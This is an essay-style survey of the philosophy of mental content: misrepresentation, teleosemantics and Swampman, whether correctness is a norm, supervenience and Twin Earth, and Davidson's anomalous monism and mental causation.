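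### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance in a swamp and forming an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing unusual. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection, his heart pumps but does not have the function of pumping, and his brain states have no content. On this view, he makes no mistake when he sees a cow across a field and says "there is a horse".

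Many people find this incredible. Some defenders of teleosemantics avoid it by adopting a theory of function that depends less on history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart would have a function immediately. Critics have attacked this theory. Anyone who gives up history also needs another way to exclude the quoverfly rule, because the reply to Kripke relied on what had helped the hoverfly's ancestors.

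Millikan and Neander think the reaction to Swampman is mistaken. Neander points out that in nature, anything as intricate as an eye has come from selection. People are therefore used to inferring functions from complicated structure, and they keep doing so in an imaginary case where the inference fails. Both also compare content to water. In 1700 someone could have imagined water that was not H₂O, but since water is H₂O, there could be no such thing. If having content is having a certain kind of history, a Swampman with beliefs is also impossible, even though we seem able to imagine him.

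Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible creature could have beliefs of another sort. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to something else can't allow even the possibility of such beliefs.

Consciousness makes the objection harder to dismiss. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and this seeming already has content. Dretske answered that consciousness depends on more than what is inside a creature at the time. Neander and Papineau think a creature could be conscious without having states that are about anything.

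Two physically identical things can differ because of their histories. A perfect duplicate of someone's daughter, for example, is not that person's daughter. But being a daughter doesn't explain why a person ducks when somebody throws a ball at her head, whereas her belief that a ball is coming seems to. Swampman would duck too, although on the historical account he has no such belief. A defender of that account can explain both his movement and Davidson's by the same physical causes, but then has to say what content adds to the explanation in Davidson's case.

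### Error without malfunction

A healthy person can mistake a cow for a horse in bad light, so a mistake differs from a malfunction such as heart failure. Haugeland argued that biological accounts can't allow for this difference, using an example that Toribio quotes. An insect-eating bird evolves to avoid yellow butterflies in a place where most of them are poisonous and most other butterflies are not. A healthy bird, in good light, then rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland held that there are no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. In his view, the bird's response can mean only what triggers it in normal birds in normal conditions, which is a yellow butterfly.

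Toribio disagrees. The bird uses yellow as a sign of poison when it looks for food, and here the sign is wrong, although the bird's eyes and brain are working well. It may go hungry as a result. If it accepts a rare poisonous orange butterfly, it may die. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation", an error for which nobody could hold the bird responsible.

Which of them is right about the bird depends on the theory of content. If its state means "poisonous", as Millikan's theory suggests, the healthy bird is wrong about the harmless butterfly. If it means "yellow", as Neander's theory suggests, the bird is right and Haugeland's description is accurate. But even Neander's theory allows healthy systems to make mistakes. In some illusions, a person with perfect eyesight may see a grey patch as red because of the colours around it.

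Millikan's hoverflies show how a system can work properly and still fail. The fly is subject to a rule about turning and also to the rule "if you see a female, catch it", and it follows the first as a means of following the second. When it darts after a distant bird, it may turn as it should, with nothing wrong with its eyes, nerves or muscles, but it still fails to catch a female. Its success depends partly on the world outside it, just as the truth of a belief does.

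Such theories can allow only some kinds of error. If nothing had ever been coloured, colour experience would have been wrong from the start, and Mendelovici counts Millikan's theory among those that have difficulty with this possibility. On that theory, a state's content is a condition that held when earlier consumers succeeded, so that condition must have held at least sometimes.

Toribio also thinks that biology can't explain mistakes for which people are answerable, such as a logician's bad inference about the sizes of cities. She draws on Charles Taylor's example of two friends who have quarrelled. One says "I'm sorry", and the words bring them together because of what they mean. A loud explosion might frighten them into making up, but it wouldn't mean anything. She argues that teleological theories reverse this order of explanation, since they explain what a state means by the success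 it brings.

Her argument combines two issues. The first is blame, but a false belief need not involve blame, as her own example of the illusion on the stairs showed. The second is how success could fix the content of a belief that no practical task depends on. Nobody's ancestors did better because they were right about quarks or next century's weather. Defenders reply that learning can create new functions, and that thinkers can recombine concepts that already have content. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no naturalistic theory yet clearly explains how people think about quarks or democracy, or even carburettors.

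### Do these functions borrow human standards?

Cash argues in *The normativity problem* that natural selection never supplies functions determinate enough for misrepresentation. When philosophers say what function a state has, they tacitly rely on human practices, especially the practice of giving people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do. If so, a theory that bases the standard on biological function would get that standard from the kind of thing it was meant to explain.

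The dispute about the kimu gives this charge some support. Price defends Millikan's reading partly by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. She thus uses our standards for good reasons to decide what a kimu's brain state means. Neander instead chooses the content that scientists need to explain how frogs see, but a critic could still ask why the needs of scientists should decide what a frog represents.

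A defender can answer that people's interests often guide which fact they mention but don't create the fact. Frogs' visual systems spread because they responded to small, dark, moving things, and they also helped to feed frogs. Biologists can discover both facts without asking what reasons a frog had. The damaged frog that snaps at a hand is also a difficult case for Cash, because its visual system has failed on every account of what that system is for.

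But a heart can fail without representing anything falsely, so failure alone doesn't amount to misrepresentation. Cash could grant that the frog's visual system has failed and deny that it has misrepresented anything. Ward's discussion of the philosopher William Ramsey suggests a defense of this position. Ramsey points out that the immune system reliably responds to infections, yet we don't usually say that its job is to represent them. Tyler Burge similarly objects that teleosemantics attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. Schulte replies that one can add a requirement, perhaps that only systems with perceptual constancy have sensory representations. A visual system has such constancy if, for example, it registers an object as the same size when the object moves further away. This requirement depends on a feature of the system, not on anybody's practice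 of giving reasons, although it would mean that the magnetic bacteria never misrepresented anything.

Cash uses evolution for a different purpose. He thinks content exists only within human practices, and that natural selection explains how those practices arose in a world that once had no people. On his view, someone who takes a cow for a horse makes a mistake by standards that people share, whereas a frog that snaps at a hand merely has something wrong with it.

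## Is correctness a norm at all?

Cash and Millikan disagree about where the standard for a mistake comes from, but both treat a mistake as a breach of some norm. Other philosophers deny this. They accept that the viewer's thought at dusk was false and still meant "horse", but they don't think it follows that she did something she ought not to have done, or that her thought was not as it should have been. The last step of the argument from misrepresentation goes from a standard that still applies when it is violated to a norm. If these philosophers are right, that step establishes less than it seems to.

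### Sorting the true from the false

The usual argument for a norm is short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it "the simple argument" and traces it to Boghossian's 1989 paper. Applied to horses, it runs as follows:

- If "horse" means horse, it is correct to apply "horse" to a thing if and only if that thing is a horse.
- So if "horse" means horse, a speaker ought to apply "horse" to a thing if and only if that thing is a horse.

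Nobody in the debate seriously disputes the first claim. Anandi Hattiangadi denies that the second follows from it, as do Glüer and Wikforss in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). In their view, "correct" may only classify things, as "over two metres" classifies people. Someone who is 1.70 metres tall has not failed at anything. Similarly, "correct" may only separate the viewer's uses of "horse" that meet their correctness condition from those that don't. Glüer and Wikforss call the connection between content and correctness conditions "normatively innocent".

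Each thought has its own correctness condition, whereas two metres is the same mark for everybody, but this difference isn't enough to make correctness a norm either. The mark set by "taller than his mother" also varies from man to man, and a man who is shorter than his mother has done nothing wrong.

Some normativists reply that correctness is more than truth. Gideon Rosen distinguishes being correct from the feature that makes something correct. If a pianist plays the notes of the Moonlight Sonata in the right order, her performance has that feature. Calling her performance correct adds that this feature is what makes such performances correct. Perhaps truth is likewise only the feature that makes a use of "horse" correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Glüer and Wikforss helped to write, answers that truth and correctness divide uses of a word in exactly the same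 way. The normativist still has to show that a theory of meaning needs the richer notion of correctness.

Lies cast doubt on the supposed obligation. Suppose the viewer sees a real horse and, to tease a friend, says that it is a cow. Daniel Whiting holds that she has broken a semantic obligation, but a slight one that other considerations can outweigh. Hattiangadi objects that if neither the speaker nor her audience cares about the truth, there is no obligation to outweigh, and that a real obligation would not disappear just because nobody cared about it. She and her allies think meaning affects what people ought to say much as the weather affects what they ought to wear. Rain gives someone who wants to stay dry a reason to take a coat, but rain is not itself normative.

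Boghossian no longer thinks that an "ought" follows. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he writes that Jones, who means plus by "+", ought to answer 125 to "68 + 57" if she wants to tell the truth, and something else if she wants to mislead. He still calls correctness normative, because to call something correct is to evaluate it by a standard. But he adds that in 1989 he used the label "fairly lightly", to name a fact that no one denies.

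None of this helps a theory that leaves no room for error. If a dispositional theory implies that Smith, who forgets to carry, is right when he answers 115, it is mistaken about which answers are true. This objection doesn't depend on any view about what Smith ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem of error has little to do with semantic obligations. The objections to causal and dispositional theories therefore stand even if correctness only classifies answers, without implying that anyone ought to give the correct ones.

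### A norm of truth for belief

A norm may be easier to find in belief than in the meanings of words. Someone who sees a horse can call it a cow to tease a friend, but she can't decide to believe it is a cow for that reason. In 2003 Boghossian defended the view that a norm of truth governs belief. On this view, a false belief is incorrect because of the kind of state belief is. The norm is hard to state, however, and different wordings have different consequences.

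| Wording of the norm | A trivial truth | The viewer's false belief |
|---|---|---|
| She ought to believe something if and only if it is true | She ought to believe it | It is not the case that she ought to have it |
| She ought to believe something only if it is true | She need not believe it | It is not the case that she ought to have it |
| She may believe something if and only if it is true | She may believe it | She may not have it |

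The first wording demands too much. If a man counts the blades of grass in his garden and gets the number right, this wording implies that everyone in the village ought to believe the garden has that many blades. It also implies that they ought to believe every other truth, which nobody could do.

The second wording makes no such demand, but Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that it doesn't prohibit anything either. Even if the viewer has no obligation to believe there is a horse, she may still be permitted to believe it. Whiting's wording, which replaces "ought" with "may", forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to count blades of grass. Critics say it is too weak to explain other norms, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. A person who formed no beliefs would never violate Whiting's norm.

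Justified false beliefs are a problem even for Whiting's wording. Suppose the light seemed good enough and the farmer had told the viewer that he kept only horses in that field. Given her evidence, she ought to believe that the animal is a horse. But since it is a cow, the norm forbids her to believe it. A defender can answer that one kind of "ought" depends on the facts and another on the evidence. Similarly, a doctor may have every reason to prescribe a drug that will in fact harm the patient.

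This answer is reasonable, but it makes the norm of truth a strange guide. To apply the norm to the animal in the field, the viewer would first have to settle whether the animal is a horse, and by then she would already have a belief about it. Glüer and Wikforss add that she would then take the norm to favour whatever belief she had reached, whether she had concluded that the animal was a horse or a cow.

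Boghossian's later view avoids these problems because it includes no rule about what to believe. He holds that a false belief is defective even when the thinker ought to have formed it given her evidence. This describes the viewer well. His opponents can reply that "defective" only means "false", but comparing belief with other attitudes suggests that it means more. The viewer might hope that the animal is a horse, or suppose it for the sake of argument. The hope and the supposition have the same false content as the belief, but neither is a mistake. So the belief must be a mistake partly because it is a belief, and not only because its content is false.

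The same comparison makes it harder to argue that content is normative. In 2003 Boghossian tried to derive the normativity of content from that of belief, claiming that nobody could grasp the notion of content without grasping the role of contents in belief. Critics have replied that desires have contents too, and that children seem to acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief. In his later essay, Boghossian attributes whatever norms there are to the various attitudes and not to the contents they share.

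### Requirements between attitudes

In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Zangwill (2009) holds that attitudes such as belief and desire, by their nature, place certain rational requirements on whoever has them. He calls this view Normative Essentialism. Seeming to see a horse makes it rational to believe there is one, and wanting to ride makes it rational to intend to ride. Imagining a horse doesn't make it rational to believe there is one, and this is part of what distinguishes imagining from seeing.

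These requirements can be outweighed. Someone who knows she is hallucinating a dagger has some reason to believe there is a dagger in front of her, but all things considered she shouldn't believe it. People can also fail to meet requirements that apply to them, so evidence that humans reason badly does not refute the view. The view also doesn't imply that people choose their beliefs, since a fear can be irrational even though nobody decided to be afraid.

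Zangwill's view handles both cases that were problems for the norm of truth. The villagers have no attitudes that would make it rational to believe anything about the number of blades in the garden, so they are not required to do so. The viewer, who seemed to see a horse and believed that there was one, did as she should. But the view does not show that misrepresentation breaches a norm, because Zangwill's norms concern only how attitudes relate to one another. He calls these norms "horizontal" and explicitly sets aside "vertical" relations between attitudes and the world, such as truth. The viewer satisfied the horizontal norms although her belief was false, and someone who believes that there is a horse in the field only because she imagined one breaks them even if her belief is true.

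A follower of Zangwill could still say that without such norms there would be no beliefs, and so no false ones. Misrepresentation in belief would then depend on norms without violating them. This is a substantial claim, but in his paper Zangwill mostly works out its consequences and doesn't defend it against theories of belief that do without norms. One consequence is that a physicalist who accepts the claim must hold that physical states realise the normative properties, as some moral realists hold that natural facts realise moral ones.

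### Where the "ought" comes from, according to Papineau

Papineau agrees that there are truths about how people ought to judge, but he doesn't think they come from content or belief. In his contribution to Papineau and Tanney (1999), *Normativity and Judgement*, he compares truth to the speed of a car. Speed is a descriptive property that some people happen to want. If you want your car to go fast, you ought to tune it. Likewise, if you want the truth about the animal in the field, you ought to look at it with a torch. Truth sometimes also has moral value, as when people's health depends on having true beliefs about smoking.

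Papineau's main example is an elderly man who realises he would be upset to learn how likely he is to develop cancer. The man believes the risk is low, and he arranges to avoid any evidence that might change his mind. His belief may well be false. Papineau can't see that the man is violating any requirement, even one that his peace of mind outweighs. A philosopher who holds that truth-seeking norms give beliefs their content has to say the man is violating a requirement.

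Papineau accepts that people have a selfish reason to want the truth when their beliefs affect what they do, because people who act sensibly on true beliefs get what they want. The viewer needs to be right about the animal if she wants to ride it. But if the man can do nothing about cancer, his belief won't guide any of his actions. Papineau also doubts that there is always a moral reason to want the truth, and asks whether it matters morally if musicologists are wrong about who played the drums on Elvis's first Sun session.

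Papineau concedes that a determined opponent can insist that the elderly man breaks a special norm of judgement, distinct from morality and self-interest. He replies that nobody has explained where such a norm would come from or why anyone should care about it. It would also duplicate the ordinary reasons people have for seeking the truth whenever they value it. And if having beliefs required sensitivity to norms of judgement, infants and animals would have no beliefs, which he finds implausible.

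The proposal explains the easy cases well. Nobody has to count blades of grass, because hardly anyone has a use for the answer. The viewer did nothing wrong if she used generally reliable methods. But Papineau presents his main thesis as conditional on a theory that explains what makes a belief true without mentioning norms. He relies on teleosemantics for this, so the disputes over what the frog's visual state means affect his account too. He also leaves one "ought" unexplained. John Broome persuaded him that "you ought to tune your car" doesn't follow from "you want speed" and "tuning is necessary for speed". One can say only that you ought, if you want speed, to tune it. Papineau replies that this is a problem for everyone and arises for cars as much as for beliefs.

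### Norms that guide nobody

Most objections to a norm of truth assume that a norm tells somebody what to do. But Jarvis argues in *Norms of Intentionality* that nobody has to follow the norms that constitute content, which apply to a belief the way a standard for mousetraps applies to a mousetrap.

Jarvis's best example is a reply to the claim that "correct" only sorts. If we merely sort objects into good and bad mouse-catchers, a broken mousetrap and a plastic spoon belong together. But only the mousetrap is failing, because only the mousetrap is supposed to catch mice. According to Jarvis, a false belief is like the mousetrap, while a person under two metres tall is like the spoon, because nobody is supposed to be taller than that.

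He uses a story about two sheets of paper to argue that the same holds for representations. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing parts of Eugene. By coincidence, Joe's mistakes are exactly the changes José proposes, so the two sheets match molecule for molecule. Joe's sheet misrepresents those streets and José's doesn't. The sheets correspond to the town equally well, so the difference must lie in what each is for. Joe's map is supposed to match the town, while the town is supposed to be changed to match José's plan.

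Maps and beliefs don't act, so the fact that nobody could believe every truth is no objection. Jarvis can also answer a dilemma that Glüer and Wikforss pose for anyone who thinks that rules determine content. If the rules must guide thinkers, then thinkers need contentful states to be guided, and a regress begins. If the rules don't guide anyone, calling them "rules" adds nothing. Jarvis replies that a norm can help explain what happens even if it guides nobody. A drinks machine has no desire to comply with anything, but it dispenses drinks partly because its makers built it to do what drinks machines are supposed to do.

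People supply the purpose of mousetraps and drinks machines, however. In biology there is no designer, and it is less clear that "supposed to" is normative in more than name. Papineau defends teleosemantics, but he thinks the phrase is normative only in name here. Natural selection may have designed his knuckles for hitting people, he says, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. Jarvis would agree about the knuckles, since he points out that a machine for torturing children works as it is supposed to when it tortures them, and that this doesn't make the torture good in any way. But he and Papineau disagree about whether any "ought" remains once we set aside what is good and what people have reason to do.

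Jarvis argues that "If you want to harass the neighbours, you ought to play loud music" contains no genuine norm, because one can replace it with "playing loud music is an effective way to harass the neighbours" and lose nothing. He thinks that claims about purposes cannot be replaced in this way, because anyone who makes them endorses a standard for the thing in question. But a biologist can say that a tapeworm's hooks are supposed to hold on to its host's gut, even if they are too weak to do so, and mean only that such hooks spread because earlier ones held on. She needn't endorse any standard for tapeworms. If a selected function is just as Neander defines it, then by Jarvis's test the biological "supposed to" seems not to express a genuine norm.

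Jarvis himself doubts that a history of selection is enough for a purpose. Some clay crystals have features that help them persist and that they pass on to new crystals, but these features don't seem to be for anything. He suggests that something has a purpose when it persists because it does some good, as a heart's pumping does for an animal. This would make purposes really normative. But a naturalist who uses purposes to explain content would then also have to explain what makes something good for an animal, which Neander's definition doesn't require.

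The viewer's mistake doesn't seem to require this extra ingredient. Selection alone gives a tapeworm's hook the function of gripping, which distinguishes a weak hook from a hair that also fails to grip. If teleosemantics can show that such functions determine content, her belief can be false even if nothing is good or bad and no one has a reason to believe otherwise.

### What naturalism has to explain

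Kripke thought the normativity of meaning immediately ruled out dispositional theories. Boghossian now thinks it shows at most that no one can analyse the concept of meaning in terms of dispositions. Natural facts might still give words their meaning. Allan Gibbard, for example, holds that the concept of meaning is normative but the property of meaning something is natural.

The opponents of normativity haven't established naturalism either, and Glüer and Wikforss say that their arguments do not support it. Even if correctness only sorts thoughts into correct and incorrect, something has to determine how the viewer's thoughts are sorted, so the disjunction problem remains. How much normativity adds to that problem depends on which of the following senses of the word a philosopher means.

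| Sense of "normative" | Does misrepresentation require it? | Does it raise a difficulty for naturalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Having correctness conditions | Yes, by definition. | Yes. A naturalist has to explain why a state has one correctness condition and not another, but need not derive an "ought". |
| Having a function that can go unfulfilled | Disputed. It does according to teleosemantics, but not according to Fodor's theory or correlational theories. | Not a special one, if a history of selection is enough for a function. If functions depend on what is good for something, a naturalist must explain that too. |
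| Giving reasons or imposing obligations | No. The viewer can have good reasons for her false belief, and the elderly man may have no reason to give up his. | Yes, but if Papineau is right, it is the general difficulty of explaining reasons and values, and content adds nothing to it. |

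## If physics fixes everything, can a physical system still be wrong?

A state can misrepresent only if it has a correctness condition, whether or not that counts as a norm in any richer sense. It is tempting to infer that no merely physical system can misrepresent anything:

- Nothing represents unless a standard of correctness applies to it.
- Physics describes what happens and contains no standards of correctness.
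- So no standard of correctness applies to a merely physical system, and it represents nothing.

The second claim is true in the sense that the concept of correctness appears in no law of physics. The concept of a cousin doesn't either, but physical facts may still settle who is whose cousin. The conclusion follows only if the physical facts leave open which standards apply. Philosophers use the concept of supervenience to say what it would take for physical facts to settle which standards apply.

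### Two ways of saying that physics fixes everything

Let A be the properties that a thing has when its states have certain contents, and let B be physical properties. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives a definition of strong supervenience from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim:

Any two things with exactly the same B-properties have exactly the same A-properties, whether they are in the same possible world or different ones.

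In other words, an exact physical duplicate of the viewer at dusk would have thoughts with the same contents, whichever world the duplicate was in. (Weak supervenience compares only things in the same world, so it allows duplicates in some other world to have no thoughts at all.) Kim also gave a version that uses □ for "necessarily":

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

On this definition, necessarily, anything with an A-property F also has some B-property G that guarantees F. This is stronger than the first definition because, for each content, it requires a physical property that guarantees it. The first definition implies this one only if we assume that combining physical properties, with words like "and", "not" and "every", always yields another physical property.

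Global supervenience says that two worlds with the same distribution of physical properties also have the same distribution of contents. Crane (1991), in *All God Has to Do*, reports Kim's objection that this allows a world to differ hugely from ours mentally when it differs physically only in the position of one hydrogen atom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* raises a similar problem for strong supervenience, which allows one man to be conscious and another not when the only physical difference between them is that one is wearing aftershave. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, still finds a strong form of global supervenience the most useful notion available.

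Either claim also depends on what "possible" means. By a law of physics, two metals can't differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat, but they might have if the laws had been different. Even a dualist can accept that, given our laws of nature, mental differences require physical differences. Physicalists usually want the stronger claim that mental differences require physical ones in every possible world.

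Neither kind of supervenience is causation. Causes usually come before their effects, whereas the dots on a television screen don't produce the picture a moment later. Any family of properties supervenes on itself, but no event causes itself. Supervenience can also run both ways. Two squares can't differ in area without differing in side length, or differ in side length without differing in area.

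Supervenience doesn't explain anything by itself. Nothing can both be a kangaroo and not be one, so no two things can differ in that respect without also differing in how dusty they are, because they can't differ in that respect at all. By definition, then, being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty, although dust has nothing to do with it. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that philosophers now more often appeal to grounding, partly because properties can covary without one depending on the other. Grounding is the relation between one fact and another that holds in virtue of it.

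### Twin Earth

If a forger copied an El Greco down to the last molecule, her canvas would have the same shapes and colours as the original, but El Greco still wouldn't have painted it. The identity of the painter, unlike the shapes and colours, doesn't supervene on what the canvas is like in itself. Hilary Putnam argued that what a word applies to is like the identity of the painter in this way.

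In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is like ours except that a different liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water", but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of these liquids. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart Twin Oscar could have been exactly alike in their feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O, and Twin Oscar's applied to XYZ.

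Suppose that a traveller had shown each of them a glass of each liquid, and that each had said "this is water" both times.

| Speaker | Of a glass of H₂O | Of a glass of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar | True | False |
| Twin Oscar | False | True |

They make the same remarks in the same state of mind, but they are wrong about different glasses.

One could object that in 1750 "water" meant "H₂O or XYZ" on both planets, so nobody on either planet was wrong to call either liquid water. Putnam answers that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. Scientists may take a long time to find out which liquids are the same. This is a plausible account of the word, but it relies on the speaker's intention to pick out a kind of liquid, and that intention also has content. Twin Earth therefore shows where some of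 the facts that fix content are, but leaves open how they fix it.

Putnam's other examples include two kinds of tree. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he confessed that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. If he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would still have been wrong, because of how other people use the word. On a Twin Earth where people use the two words the other way round, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him could say the same thing about a beech and be right. (This example also avoids a flaw in the story about water. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two Oscars can't be exact duplicates.)

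Some philosophers divide content into an inner part, which the two Oscars share, and an outer part that comes from the environment. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) discusses Colin McGinn's view that psychological laws can treat the outer part as a variable. Even if McGinn is right, the inner part alone doesn't determine which glass Oscar is wrong about. Whether a thought is false also depends, more obviously, on the surroundings. If a duplicate of the viewer at dusk had the same pattern of light on her retina but was looking at a real horse, her thought would be true.

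If Putnam's argument extends from words to thoughts, as many philosophers believe, content doesn't supervene on what is inside a person's skull. The base must include her surroundings, and also her history if Swampman has no thoughts. This is compatible with physicalism. Lalor borrows the name "vapid materialism" from Haugeland for the doctrine that the physical properties of the whole universe fix everything else. That doctrine doesn't imply that the physical properties of a person's brain fix what she is thinking about. But the dependence of content on surroundings would limit what anyone can learn by looking inside a system. Someone who had perfect scans of both Oscars' brains but didn't know which planet each man came from could not tell which of them was thinking about H₂O.

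### An illegal move

Facts about surroundings and history can settle whether something breaks a rule. Suppose a player in each of two chess clubs slides a bishop straight up the board. The move is illegal in one club, but the members of the other agreed years ago to play a variant that allows it. So the movement of the piece alone doesn't settle whether the move is legal. But if a third club matched the first in every move, in its players and history, and in everything its members have agreed to and enforce, there seems to be nothing that could make the bishop's move legal there.

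R. M. Hare made the same point about morality in 1952. He held that we can't call St Francis a good man and also say that another man might have behaved the same way in the same circumstances without being good. Someone who agrees with Hare can still deny that any argument leads from what is to what ought to be, because supervenience implies only that the norms can't vary while the facts stay the same.

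The chess example doesn't prove that physics fixes content, because the members' agreement depends on what they think and intend, so the base already includes states with content. A physicalist has to add that physical facts settle those thoughts too, which a dualist will deny. The example does remove one reason for thinking that physics couldn't fix content, which is that content involves a standard of correctness.

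Crane doubts that analogies with ethics and aesthetics help the physicalist. He asks whether God, having created the particles and the laws of physics, would also have to create laws linking physical facts to thoughts. If so, the physical facts alone do not fix everything. If not, Crane argues, thoughts have no place in the causal order, because causes and effects fall under laws. Nobody expects an object's beauty to cause anything, but naturalists want thoughts to have a place in the causal order.

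A physicalist can answer that no extra law is needed to link physical facts to thoughts. In the same way, the right dots on a screen form a picture of a horse without any extra law, even though there are reliable generalisations about which dots form which pictures. This answer works only if the links between physical facts and thoughts hold in every possible world. Crane thinks they hold only in worlds with our laws of nature, and philosophers still disagree about this.

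Even if representation is normative, a wholly physical viewer can mistake a cow for a horse. Normativity would show that physical systems can't represent only if physical duplicates with the same surroundings and history could differ in which of their thoughts were false. The need for a standard gives no reason to think they could, since chess clubs that match in all these respects also have the same rules.

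### Why these facts fix this standard

A physicalist who says only that content supervenes on physical facts has not explained why the viewer's state means "horse". Content would supervene on physical facts just as well if her brain, surroundings and history had made the state mean "horse or cow at dusk". William Lycan coined the word "superdupervenience" for supervenience that comes with an explanation. Philosophers respond in different ways to the demand for such an explanation.

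Reductionists identify content with something physical or biological to try to explain why the physical facts fix it. Being water is being H₂O, so there is no further question about why H₂O is always water. Likewise, if meaning "horse" is having a certain history of selection or learning, there is no further question about why that history brings that content. But reductionists still have to find the right identification, and even defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what a frog's visual state means.

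Non-reductionists believe content is real and depends on physical facts, but can't be defined in physical terms. They can point out that we often explain particular cases without a definition. For example, the club's agreement explains why the bishop's move was illegal, although nobody can define "illegal" in terms of particles. Critics reply that unless someone can say in general why physical facts give rise to content, the dependence has a technical name but no explanation.

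Eliminativists deny that there are any facts about content, so they have none to explain. Supervenience then holds trivially, since things without contents can't differ in content. But on this view the viewer at dusk made no mistake, and it is hard to see how eliminativists could say that people who believe in content are mistaken.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson's non-reductive theory combines strict causal laws with a mental realm governed by rationality. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, starts from three principles:

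1. Some mental events have physical causes or effects.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

A strict law takes account of everything that could prevent the effect. The principles seem to conflict. Suppose the cow's coming into view caused the viewer to believe there was a horse. The second principle implies that a strict law covers these events, but the third seems to rule out such a law.

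Davidson's solution depends on how people describe events. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but no law connects newsworthy events with collapsing bridges. One event causes another however anyone describes them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. So when the viewer came to believe that there was a horse, that event must have had another description that fits a strict law. Davidson thought only physics could provide a closed system of strict laws, so this description must be physical. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so forming the belief was a physical event.

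Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and anomalous because they fall under no strict laws when we describe them as mental. Earlier identity theorists had expected to need laws correlating kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Davidson instead used the absence of such laws as a premise.

Davidson's main reason for the third principle is that nothing counts as having a mind unless it is largely rational. When we work out what people believe, we look for an interpretation that makes them mostly consistent and mostly right, and we revise it as we learn more about them. We can still say that the viewer mistook a cow for a horse, since a sensible person could make that mistake in bad light. Physicists don't have to interpret the events they study as reasonable. Davidson concluded that no strict laws can link beliefs to physical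 states, because we attribute the two on different kinds of evidence.

He illustrates the difficulty with an attempt to define in behavioural terms the belief that there is life on Mars. Saying "yes" when asked could count as believing it only if the person understands English, means to answer and has noticed the question. Each condition we add to repair the definition is itself mental.

The example is a persuasive objection to definitions, but the principle needs a stronger argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, none of the arguments from rationality clearly rules out strict laws. The entry also says that Davidson's later defence of the second principle supports only laws that hold other things being equal, and that he allowed such laws about the mind too. *Norms and Laws in a Natural World* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, argues that thought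 can still be normative even if there are psychological laws.

Davidson added that two events can't be alike in all physical respects and differ mentally. He suggested that physical vocabulary may still fail to capture the mental, just as no description of the shapes and order of symbols in a consistent formal language picks out all and only the true sentences. He warned against pressing the analogy, since he had no proof for the mental case. But if physical duplicates must have the same beliefs, there seems to be a strict law that anyone in a certain total physical state has a certain belief. Davidson replied that he needed only weak supervenience, which applies only to duplicates within the same possible world. He then has to explain why duplicates must think alike within a world but not across worlds. In another reply, he suggested that the dependence holds only other things being equal,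 which avoids strict laws but may be too loose for many physicalists.

### What does content cause?

The viewer believes that there is a horse and fetches a saddle. If Davidson is right, her belief is a physical event, and strict physical laws account for the movements of her arms and legs. Kim objected that this leaves no causal role for the content of her belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his argument, a causal explanation gives a sufficient condition for an effect, which seems to leave no room for another, independent explanation. Dretske illustrated the worry with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may come from Hoboken, but that isn't why the window broke. Twin Earth seems to make the problem worse, because the two Oscars can reach for a glass with identical movements while thinking about different liquids.

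Davidson first replied that events, not properties, cause things, so it makes no sense to ask whether the content or the physical properties did the causing. His critics can instead ask what the content explains.

His fuller answer is that there are two things to explain. Suppose Jane waves to a friend. We can ask why her hand went up and down, and the physical properties of events in her brain may give a complete answer. We can also ask why she waved, and the answer that she wanted to greet her friend shows what she saw in doing it. If she said instead that brain activity had made her muscles contract, the person who asked would be mystified. A longer physical explanation wouldn't help, because no strict laws connect the physical properties with her wanting or her waving. The two explanations answer different questions, so the physical one doesn't exclude the one that gives her reason.

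Davidson holds that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Jane may also have wanted to swat a fly and to relieve a cramp. Either desire would make sense of her movement, but only the one that caused it explains it. This account also covers mistakes. The viewer fetched the saddle because she believed there was a horse, and this belief explains what she did even though there was no horse.

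The answer works less well for effects outside the mind. We ordinarily say that the saddle is now in the field because of what the viewer believed. Her belief gave her a reason to carry the saddle, but a saddle does not move for reasons. If only physics explains where the saddle is, Kim's objection still applies to that effect.

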